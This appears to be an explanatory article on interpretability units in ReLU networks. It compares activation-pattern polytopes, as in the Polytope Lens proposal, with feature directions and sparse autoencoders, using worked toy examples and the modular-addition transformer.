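# Polytopes and activation patterns as units of interpretability

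## On/off patterns, linear regions and the search for a unit of meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs through their internal computations. Most of this work requires researchers to first choose which parts of the network to label, such as single artificial neurons, weighted combinations of neurons or whole layers. Activation patterns are another candidate. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a simple and widely used type of artificial neuron, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the list of which neurons are on is that input's activation pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a flat-sided region, or polytope. Inside that region, the whole network just multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

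In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed groups of linear regions as the basic units of meaning in a network. The main alternative is the direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers now look for directions mostly with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn a large set of them.

### What a basic unit is for

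In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. When a test fails, either the hypothesis or the division into parts needs to change.

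A part that keeps its meaning from one input to the next needs a label only once, and researchers can combine a modest number of these reusable labels to predict what happens on an input nobody has tried. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the underlying property "decomposability", which means that a network's internal state breaks into features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features. Without it, a person would have to hold the whole model in mind at once. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make reuse part of their definition of a concept, which is a distinct unit of information that recurs recognisably across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. They also want causal evidence that raising or suppressing whatever supposedly represents a concept changes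 the associated behaviour.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a wrong choice of parts can ruin everything built on it. There may also be no single right choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to biology and neuroscience, where good explanations work at several levels and no level has a special claim to be the real one. If networks are similar, regions could be the better unit for some purposes and directions for others, and success at prediction and control would matter more than any claim to have found the network's true parts.

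### Neurons, directions and superposition

The neuron is the obvious first choice of unit. Ideally, a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons in vision models are monosemantic but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher doesn't learn much from knowing that one is firing. Black and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

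A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. On the directions view each feature has its own arrow, and the network's internal state is the sum of the arrows for whatever features are present, each stretched according to its strength. Which way an arrow points gives the meaning, and its length gives the amount. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". (The word "feature" has no settled sense in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, entries in a learned dictionary and components of circuits among its current meanings.)

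A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly so. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny model to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of the others. ReLU neurons can filter this out, since a neuron outputs zero when its input stays below its threshold.

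Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because when a network has more features than neurons, some features have to share a neuron. But superposition was demonstrated in toy models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

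*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two small ReLU networks that sort points of a square into its four quadrants, both with over 99% accuracy. One has four neurons in its first layer, which encode left, right, up and down. The other has only three. In that network, several parts of the square share neurons, and the remaining part has no neuron to itself but is marked by the neurons being off together. The joint on/off state therefore carries information that a label for any single neuron would leave out.

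### The activation pattern and its region

A ReLU neuron adds a constant, the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs to get its pre-activation, z. It outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and is on when z > 0 and off when z ≤ 0. The activation pattern is the list of these states, 1 for on and 0 for off, for every neuron in a chosen set of layers. Black and colleagues call it a spline code, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) write it with plus and minus signs in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The chosen layers can start partway through the network. For example, patterns over layers 5 to 8 divide up the space of vectors that enter layer 5. The pattern does not record how strongly each neuron fires.

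Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

The first neuron switches along the line x₁ = 0, the second along x₂ = 0 and the third along x₁ + x₂ = 1. Three digits allow eight patterns, but these lines cut the plane into only seven pieces. The missing pattern is 001, which would require x₁ and x₂ to each be zero or less and yet add up to more than 1.

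| Pattern | Inputs in the region | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

The input (0.2, 0.3) produces pre-activations 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so its pattern is 110 and y = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The input (0.9, 0.8) produces 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so its pattern is 111 and y = 2 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.3. Inputs with the same pattern share a formula but can give different values of y. For example, (0.1, 0.1) also has pattern 110, but its y is 0.2.

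The formulas in the table are affine maps, meaning multiplication by a fixed matrix followed by the addition of a fixed vector. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, write a network with one hidden layer in a form that makes this visible:

y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. D is a diagonal matrix with the activation pattern along its diagonal, so it keeps the values of the neurons that are on and sets the rest to zero. While the pattern stays the same, the network multiplies x by the single matrix W₂DW₁ and adds the constant W₂Db₁ + b₂. In the example, W₁ has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), b₁ is (0, 0, −1), W₂ is (1, 1, −2) and b₂ is zero. With 1, 1, 0 on the diagonal of D, W₂DW₁ is (1, 1) and the constant is 0. With 1, 1, 1, W₂DW₁ is (−1, −1) and the constant is 2. A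 deeper network has one such diagonal matrix per hidden layer, so with two hidden layers x is multiplied by W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

This picture is older than its use in interpretability. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, noted that the set of active units stays fixed within each region, so each region has its own linear model. Pascanu and colleagues counted regions to compare deep networks with shallow ones, and Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, described convolutional, residual and other standard architectures in the same piecewise form.

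### Why every region is convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. For one hidden layer, it is easy to show that every region is convex. Each digit of the pattern corresponds to one linear inequality, such as x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0, and the points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A region is the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities, so it is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

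Convexity seems harder to prove for deeper layers, because a later neuron's pre-activation is not a linear function of the input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) solves this by fixing the digits in order. Once the first layer's digits are fixed, that layer's outputs are affine functions of x. The second layer's pre-activations are then also affine in x, so each second-layer digit adds one more linear inequality, and the same step repeats through to the last layer. Convexity matters for labelling regions because any blend of two inputs from a region is also in that region and undergoes the same map. Convex regions can still be large. In the example, only 110 is a closed triangle, and the other six regions are unbounded.

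Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions. A *linear region* is a connected part of input space where the output has a constant slope, even if the activation pattern changes within it. If the output weight on h₃ were 0 instead of −2, patterns 110 and 111 would both give y = x₁ + x₂, and their two activation regions would together form one linear region. Linear regions need not be convex. For example, a function that is zero everywhere outside a triangle has a linear region that surrounds the triangle, and a network that computes the function divides that region into convex pieces, one for each pattern.

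Nair and Hinton observed that if every bias is zero, multiplying an input by a positive number cannot turn any neuron on or off, in any layer. The regions are then cones that spread out from the origin, and an input's pattern depends only on its direction. The third neuron in the example has a bias of −1, so doubling (0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.6) turns it on and changes the pattern from 110 to 111.

### Neighbouring regions and bent boundaries

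Hamming distance, the usual measure of how far apart two patterns are, is the number of positions at which they differ. Patterns 110 and 111 are at distance 1, and 000 and 111 are at distance 3. Crossing a boundary normally flips a single neuron, so neighbouring regions are at distance 1. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) build a graph with a node for each region and a link between any two regions whose patterns are at distance 1. For the three-neuron network, the graph is a cube with one corner, 001, missing.

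Neighbouring maps are closely related. Turning on the third neuron adds −2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the output whichever other neurons are on, so the formulas for 110 and 111 differ by the same amount as those for 100 and 101. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove that in networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under mild conditions, regularities of this sort generate all the polynomial relations among the regions' matrices. Neighbouring maps can still be very different, as when the slope reverses from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) between 110 and 111, which are a Hamming distance of 1 apart. Black and colleagues expect patterns a small distance apart to have similar maps, provided that no neuron's weights are unusually large.

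Neurons in a second layer can have boundaries that bend. Suppose a fourth neuron, h₄ = ReLU(y − 0.25), takes y as its input. It switches wherever y equals 0.25. From the table, this is the vertical line x₁ = 0.25 in region 100, the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0.25 in 110, and the horizontal line x₂ = 0.25 in 010. These pieces join into one broken line with corners at (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25). Further out, where y has fallen back to 0.25, there is another broken line with corners at (1.75, 0) and (0, 1.75). All four corners lie on boundaries of the first layer. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in general, for all but a negligible set of weights, a later neuron's boundary is flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary.

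The fourth neuron is on in the strip between the two broken lines. The strip is not convex, but the first layer cuts it into convex pieces. Every region except 000, where y is always 0, splits in two, making 13 regions in total.

Depth also makes the Hamming distance between two points' patterns only a lower bound on the number of boundaries that the straight line between them crosses. Along the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the pattern changes from 1100 to 1101, then 1111, then 1110. The line crosses three boundaries, but the Hamming distance between its endpoints is 1 because the fourth neuron turns on and then off again. This cannot happen with a single hidden layer, where each boundary is flat and a straight line crosses it at most once.

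### Reading a region's map

Within its region, an affine map gives the network's output exactly, which a neuron's label usually can't do, but people may still struggle to interpret the map. Chu and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. Their method, OpenBox, computes the map for every region that contains a training example. For ankle boots against bags, the weights in the region with the most images highlighted the boot's ankle and heel. For coats against pullovers, a harder pair, the weights were cluttered and hard to read. They became legible, highlighting the collar and breast for coats and the shoulders for pullovers, only when the team trained the network under a constraint that favoured sparse, non-negative weights. The constraint lowered test accuracy only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

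Even in these networks, which had only ten hidden neurons each, a readable map describes the inputs of one region, and the geometry doesn't guarantee that the same interpretation will hold in a neighboring region.

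## The case for regions as the basic units

Black and colleagues, then at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published their proposal on 23 September 2022. Their unit is a group of neighbouring regions, since labelling regions one at a time would be hopeless in a large network. They start from the failings of neurons and directions, then add that a ReLU network is exactly affine inside each region. They also claim that the network processes inputs from neighbouring regions in much the same way. The proposal depends most on this claim, because without it every region would need its own label.

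### Where neurons and directions fall short

Since many neurons are polysemantic, researchers look for directions instead. But Black and colleagues argue that superposition must make some directions polysemantic too, because a measurement along one of them picks up traces of others. (A defender of directions could reply that each one still stands for a single feature and that only the measurement is contaminated.)

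Black and colleagues use two hypothetical neurons to show how thresholds filter out this interference. One responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and the other to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a later "car" neuron can turn on, while the later neurons for cats, clocks, dogs and dumbbells get too little input to reach their thresholds. The joint meaning of the two neurons therefore depends on which later neurons turn on, which a direction in the earlier layer doesn't capture.

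A second problem with the directions view is that scaling up an activation vector in a ReLU network can push later neurons across their thresholds and change the direction of the activations in later layers. On the directions view, scaling should only make the vector's features stronger. That would be true in a purely linear network, where doubling the activations in one layer doubles every output score and the top class stays on top. Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier. The direction in that layer stayed the same, but the network's classification changed from cougar to cheetah.

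The three-neuron network from the previous section has the same property. Along the diagonal, where both inputs equal t, the output rises as 2t until t = 0.5, where the third neuron turns on. It then falls as 2 − 2t, becoming negative once t passes 1. If a positive output meant "cougar" and a negative one "cheetah", stretching (0.25, 0.25) to (1.25, 1.25) would change the prediction from cougar to cheetah without changing the input's direction. This effect depends on the biases. Without them, stretching an input would not change its activation pattern, so the predicted class would stay the same.

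Black and colleagues accept, up to a point, two obvious objections to the cougar experiment. The first is that scaling often leads to a related class, such as from cougar to cheetah, which suggests that directions do carry meaning. The second is that nobody should expect a network to behave sensibly on activations far larger than any it normally produces. Black and colleagues agree, but they point out that the directions view doesn't specify the range of sizes over which a direction keeps its meaning, and they want a unit that does.

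Black and colleagues also argue that a complete dictionary of feature directions would not be enough. Whether a neuron turns on depends on its total input, so each combination of features can produce its own pattern of interference. In the three-neuron network, the inputs (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) each give an output of 0.6, with the third neuron off. The combined input (0.6, 0.6) turns that neuron on, and the output is 0.8 instead of the 1.2 predicted by adding the separate effects. They acknowledge that this might not matter if interference were negligible on the inputs a network actually receives.

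### A code for a place and a route

Inside a single region, these difficulties disappear. The thresholds no longer matter, so the effects of two changes to the input add up, and doubling a change doubles its effect. Black and colleagues treat each region as a small linear network. They expect a direction to keep the same meaning at every scale within a region, though it might need a different interpretation elsewhere.

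All inputs in a region share a map that fixes how the output responds to changes in the input, but the output itself can still vary across the region, so a region need not have one meaning. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. They took the regions around 1,000 test images and searched each one for points that the network would assign to each of the ten digits. In a network trained with a low learning rate, the average region contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes. With a learning rate ten times higher, the average was 1.1, although both networks were about 98% accurate. The search covered the whole of each region, including points that need not look like digits, so these results do not show that real sevens and real twos often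 share a region.

Black and colleagues compute each code over a block of layers, from layer L to layer L+K, so each code corresponds to a region in the space of vectors that enter layer L. For instance, the vectors that enter inception5a, a late layer of InceptionV1, have 40,768 dimensions, and the codes computed from there to the output divide up that space. Starting from an earlier layer includes more neurons and divides the space much more finely.

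The same code also lists which paths through the block are open, since a signal passes only through neurons that are on. In the three-neuron network, the first input can reach the output through the first neuron, with weight 1 × 1 = 1, or through the third, with weight 1 × (−2) = −2. In region 110 only the first path is open, so the output's slope with respect to that input is 1. In region 111 both are open, and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. In general, each entry of a region's matrix is the sum of the weights of the open paths from one input to one output.

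A code that spans several layers identifies both a set of inputs and the computation the network performs on them, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal. If only pictures of cats produced a certain group of codes, a researcher would also know which neurons carried the signal for those pictures. A direction in one layer describes a state of that layer, and the researcher still has to work out what later layers do with it.

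### Features as groups of regions

The activation patterns of two regions that share a wall normally differ at only one neuron, so every path through the network that avoids that neuron is the same in both. Black and colleagues therefore expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps, unless a neuron has unusually large weights. For the same reason, they treat the Hamming distance between activation patterns as a guide to how much the maps of more distant regions are likely to differ.

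A network can treat two inputs alike by mapping them to nearby regions of a hidden layer, where they will undergo nearly the same transformation. Black and colleagues therefore define a feature as "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations". They compare single regions to atoms and groups of regions to molecules. As evidence, they report experiments that clustered inputs by activation pattern, in which most clusters seemed to have one meaning.

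"Nearby" can mean close in space or close in code. With one hidden layer, the two are tightly linked. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) proves that regions whose codes differ in one digit share a wall, assuming each neuron's boundary is a single flat surface. In deeper networks, boundaries bend, and such regions may not share a wall. In the four-neuron network from the previous section, regions 1100 and 1110 differ in one digit but lie on opposite sides of the strip where the fourth neuron is on. Grouping regions by code may therefore put together inputs that lie far apart. This could be useful if the network treats those inputs alike, but the group would not be a neighbourhood in space.

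### How much one boundary changes

How similar neighbouring maps must be is a question that algebra can partly answer. Suppose that two regions differ only in the state of one neuron. The layers before this neuron apply the same matrix, P, to the input on both sides of the wall. The layers after it also have the same open neurons on both sides, so the outputs respond to this neuron's signal through the same column of numbers, q. Let w be the row of weights coming into the neuron. Turning the neuron on then adds exactly the routes that pass through it:

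A_on − A_off = q(wP)

Here A_on and A_off are the matrices of the two regions. The right-hand side is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one (or zero, if either factor is zero). Its size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the product of two norms:

‖A_on − A_off‖ = ‖q‖ × ‖wP‖

The first norm measures how strongly the outputs respond to the neuron, and the second measures how strongly the neuron responds to the input. In a network with one hidden layer, these are the norms of the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights.

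The formula supports the case for regions in two ways. First, neighbouring maps give the same output at their shared boundary. Their outputs differ by q times the neuron's pre-activation, which is zero on the boundary and grows gradually on either side. Second, because the difference between the maps is rank-one, it depends on only one direction of the input. In a classifier with 784 input pixels, two neighbouring maps respond identically to changes along 783 of 784 independent directions.

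But the two norms in the formula need not be small. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron has incoming weights (1, 1), with norm √2, and an outgoing weight of −2, with norm 2. The product of the norms is 2√2, or about 2.83. Flipping the third digit, from region 110 to region 111, reverses the map's gradient from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The change is (−2, −2), which also has length 2√2, twice the length of either gradient.

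Changing one digit can fully reverse a map only if the map has rank one, as every map with a single output does. A classifier with ten outputs usually has maps of higher rank, which one digit cannot fully reverse. The change can still be much larger than the rest of the map, since crossing a boundary might turn on a neuron with enormous weights. When a reader asked how tightly neighbouring maps constrain each other, Sharkey proposed measuring the size of the difference matrix and conceded that it "can be arbitrarily large" if the weights are unbounded.

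Adjacent regions can also have different patterns but the same linear function. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that this can happen when a whole layer is off. In the formula, q is then zero, because every route from the neuron to the output is blocked. Changing one digit of the pattern can therefore leave the linear function unchanged or alter nearly all of it. Whether neighbouring regions usually have similar functions is an empirical question about trained networks.

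Zhang and Wu found fairly direct evidence that nearby regions in digit classifiers are sensitive to similar changes in the input. Starting from each of 1,000 test images, they moved a short distance in 100 random directions, chosen so that the move would not alter the output scores under the original region's map. In each new region they entered, they computed the direction of input change that would shift the balance between the two leading classes. These directions stayed close to the one in the original region. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, weakened the similarity slightly. However, the networks were small and the moves were very short.

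Slopes at nearby inputs tend to be less similar in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks with one number as input, one as output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They measured the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed in small steps as neurons switched on or off, resembling Brownian motion. With 24 layers, the slopes at adjacent inputs looked like unrelated noise.

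The gradients for two inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper because the inputs share a smaller fraction of their active routes through it. Balduzzi and colleagues consider two typical inputs that each activate half the neurons in every layer, with a quarter active for both. Half of the neurons active for one input are therefore also active for the other. A route is active only if every neuron along it is active, so in a network with L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active routes. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, or about one in a thousand for ten layers. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry signals past each layer, the correlation can fall much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√L.

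These results concern networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The theorem also does not contradict the claim about immediate neighbours, because two typical inputs differ in many digits rather than one. But it limits how far we can expect a group of similar regions to extend in a deep network, since small differences at each wall can add up quickly.

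The evidence from large trained networks is more favourable to the proposal. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on photographs, with a fifth of the labels deliberately scrambled. They counted the regions along short paths between each training image and slightly shifted copies of it, and measured how far the network's output along those paths departed from a straight line. The paths always crossed more regions in wider networks. The departure from a straight line grew at first, peaked at about the width where the network could just fit all its training labels, and then shrank as the networks became wider and more accurate on new images. Beyond that peak, the output bent less even though the paths crossed more regions, which implies that the linear maps in neighbouring regions had become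 more alike.

The same experiments cast doubt on Hamming distance as a measure of how much changes. Across individual paths, the number of regions crossed had little relation to how far the output bent, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 depending on the network and how Gamba and colleagues trained it. The likely reason is that crossing some boundaries changes the function far more than crossing others, while Hamming distance counts them all equally. The same reason applies to the difference between two matrices, though that is not quite the same quantity as bending. A distance that weighted each digit by ‖q‖ × ‖wP‖ would take account of this, but the weights would then vary from one part of the space to another.

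If neighbouring maps are similar enough, one linear model should be able to replace a whole group of them. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) built a prediction method on this idea in *REALM*. They consider single regions too fine to use directly, because a trained network may give almost every input its own activation pattern. They first train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, then cluster the wide network's activation patterns into a small number of groups and fit a linear model to each. For each prediction, they blend the models of the groups whose typical patterns are closest to the input's. They use a separate, simpler model to explain which input features put the input in those groups.

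Cheng and colleagues report accuracy competitive with similar methods on six datasets. That makes groups of patterns a workable basis for approximating a network, but it is weaker support for the claim about features. The groups come from the imitation rather than the original network, and the linear models are newly fitted to the data, so the predictions could be good even if the original network's own maps within a group did not resemble one another.

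### Representational flow

Labelling groups of regions would only catalogue them. To describe what a network does with them, Black and colleagues suggest tracking representational flow, which is how groups of inputs move towards or away from each other from layer to layer.

In representational convergence, inputs that lie far apart but mean the same thing end up close together. For example, two photographs of cats can differ in almost every pixel, but a classifier has to map them to nearby points in a later layer. In representational divergence, inputs that start close together but differ in meaning end up far apart. A network achieves both by applying suitable affine maps to the regions that contain these inputs.

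The three-neuron network gives a small example of convergence. The points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) both give an output of 0.2, while the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), gives 1. No single affine map could do this, because an affine map always sends a midpoint to the midpoint of the results, which here would be 0.2. The network uses one map near the origin and one with the opposite slope further out. All three points lie in the same direction from the origin, so an account based only on direction could not explain why their outputs differ. For Black and colleagues, the main benefit of thinking in terms of flow is that it can describe how vectors with the same direction but different sizes take different paths.

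They suggested representational flow as a possible language for future explanations but reported no experiment that used it to explain a network. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) takes a somewhat similar approach. It defines a concept as a region, or a union of regions, and traces a language model's internal state through such regions layer by layer. But each of its regions belongs to a word in the model's vocabulary and contains the final-layer states for which that word gets the highest score. A category such as "pet" is the union of the regions for "dog", "cat" and so on. Each region therefore has a meaning from the start, unlike an activation pattern.

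### The three predictions

Black and colleagues drew three predictions from their argument and gave their own verdict on each.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A polysemantic direction overlaps with several groups of regions, each of which has one meaning. | Supported |
| Boundaries are denser between inputs with different features, such as images of different classes, than between similar inputs. | Supported |
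| When an activation vector is scaled, the predicted class tends to change where the vector crosses many boundaries. | Partly supported |

The clustering experiments support the first prediction, but they also found many directions that seemed to have one meaning. For the second prediction, the measured difference in density was statistically clear but small.

The third was meant to provide a way to tell how far a direction can be scaled before its meaning changes, which the directions view lacks. Black and colleagues found that boundaries were dense when they shrank activation vectors and sparse when they enlarged them, yet many class changes happened as the vectors were enlarged. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

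The diagonal of the three-neuron network shows that the class can change without a boundary nearby. The only boundary beyond the origin is at t = 0.5, but the output does not change sign until t = 1, well inside region 111. Crossing a boundary changes the slope of the output, but the sign may change only farther along. This weakens the inference that inputs with the same map have the same meaning, which the definition of a feature also depends on.

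### What the proposal leaves in place

Black and colleagues describe regions as a modification of the directions view rather than a replacement for it. Inside a region the two views coincide, and they note that vectors in nearby regions usually point in similar directions. Some directions may keep their meaning across all or most regions. Researchers had already used directions to reverse-engineer parts of an image classifier and rebuild them by hand.

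A direction that is valid everywhere needs only a label, but one that is valid only locally also needs a description of where it applies. Black and colleagues call regions much harder to reason about than directions and hold that they must bring better predictions to be worth the trouble. They say they are "not sure" whether the gains justify the added difficulty. They also acknowledge that a view built around nonlinearities may add little if networks represent most things linearly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the directions view already allows for nonlinear steps between one set of meaningful directions and the next.

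Sharkey has since moved to a different kind of unit. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), he described a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

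## The case for directions and sparse dictionaries

In his reply to the 2022 proposal, Neel Nanda argued that the directions view already allows for nonlinear steps. Researchers read directions between these steps, and interpretability research tries to find out how a ReLU layer turned one set of meaningful directions into the next. The layer needs its ReLUs for this because a linear map can only mix the directions it receives.

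Nanda also pointed out that every ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. The fact that a network is exactly affine within each region is therefore not evidence that the regions are meaningful. Black and colleagues would have to show that thinking in regions makes a trained network easier to explain. They had said earlier in the exchange that an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere. Nanda could accept this, because on the directions view the activations at each stage can still be described as a list of directions, and the nonlinearities belong to the step from one stage to the next.

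### Addition on a circle

Nanda's example was a small transformer trained to do modular addition, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). A transformer combines layers of neurons with attention, which moves information between positions in the input. This one had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7. The network had 512 ReLU neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too.

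The network solves the task by placing each number on a circle and adding angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a sits at angle wa. The first layer represents a by the cosine and sine of this angle, and does the same for b. The attention and neuron layers then combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

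The output layer gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. At k = 14, one of the frequencies the network uses, 100 is 44/113 of the way round the circle and 20 is 54/113. These add up to 98/113, which is the position of 7, since 14 × 7 = 98.

With a single frequency, the margin would be tiny, because the nearest wrong answer is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer. Each frequency needs one direction for its cosine and one for its sine, so the five frequencies need ten directions in the space of 512 neurons.

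Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relied on these ten directions. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that lay along them, the network's error, or loss, fell by half from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed that part and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The nonlinear step is essential because the formulas for the total angle multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which no linear map can do. Nanda and colleagues explained this step by describing what individual neurons compute, without listing which neurons are on for which inputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

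This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a network with thresholds has to be explained through its regions. But the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and the case is favourable to directions. The task has a known mathematical structure, and the network had no need for superposition because ten directions fit easily into 512 dimensions. Much of the argument for regions concerns the interference that superposition causes.

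The example also only partly fits the idea of a feature as a direction whose length gives its strength. A cosine alone cannot distinguish an angle from its mirror image, so reading a number's position on the circle takes two directions. The natural unit here is a circle in a plane, where the angle carries the meaning.

### Normalisation and the size of a vector

Nanda first asked Black and colleagues about the cougar problem, in which stretching an activation vector changes what later layers do with it. GPT-2 and similar language models apply a step called LayerNorm before each layer of neurons. It subtracts the average from a vector's entries and rescales the result to a standard length. This rescaling would do no harm if features were directions, but it could move a vector from one region to another if features were regions. Nanda suggested that training with LayerNorm should therefore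 favour meaningful directions, and Black and colleagues agreed that this was reasonable.

*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* explains that LayerNorm sends a vector and all its positive multiples to the same point, so the next layer of neurons receives the same input whatever the vector's original length. That rules out the cougar effect for a single layer. But the post defines "monosemantic" to mean that these vectors all undergo the same affine map. This is weaker than having one meaning, because many classes can share a map, as in the digit classifiers described earlier.

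The result also covers only scaling the whole vector, as a reader of the post pointed out and its author accepted. A language model's internal state usually contains many features at once, and strengthening one of them changes the vector's direction. For example, if we skip LayerNorm's subtraction of the average and only rescale to length 1, the state (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the first entry gives (6, 4), which rescales to about (0.83, 0.55), so the second feature has weakened even though only the first was changed. Such a change in direction can move the vector across a boundary. LayerNorm makes the vector's overall size harmless, but a feature's effect may still change when other features do.

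### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nanda and colleagues knew roughly what to look for from trigonometry. Researchers have no such guide for ordinary language, so they needed a way to find directions without knowing in advance what the directions meant. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do this by learning a dictionary of directions and using a few of them at a time to rebuild a layer's activations.

Let x be a vector of n activations from the network under study. The SAE's encoder computes a strength for each of its m dictionary entries, where m is usually many times larger than n:

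z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Most of the strengths in z should be zero. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and biases over millions of activation vectors to reduce this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and the constant λ balances the two. After training, a researcher collects the texts on which an entry is strongest and labels the entry, or asks a language model to do so.

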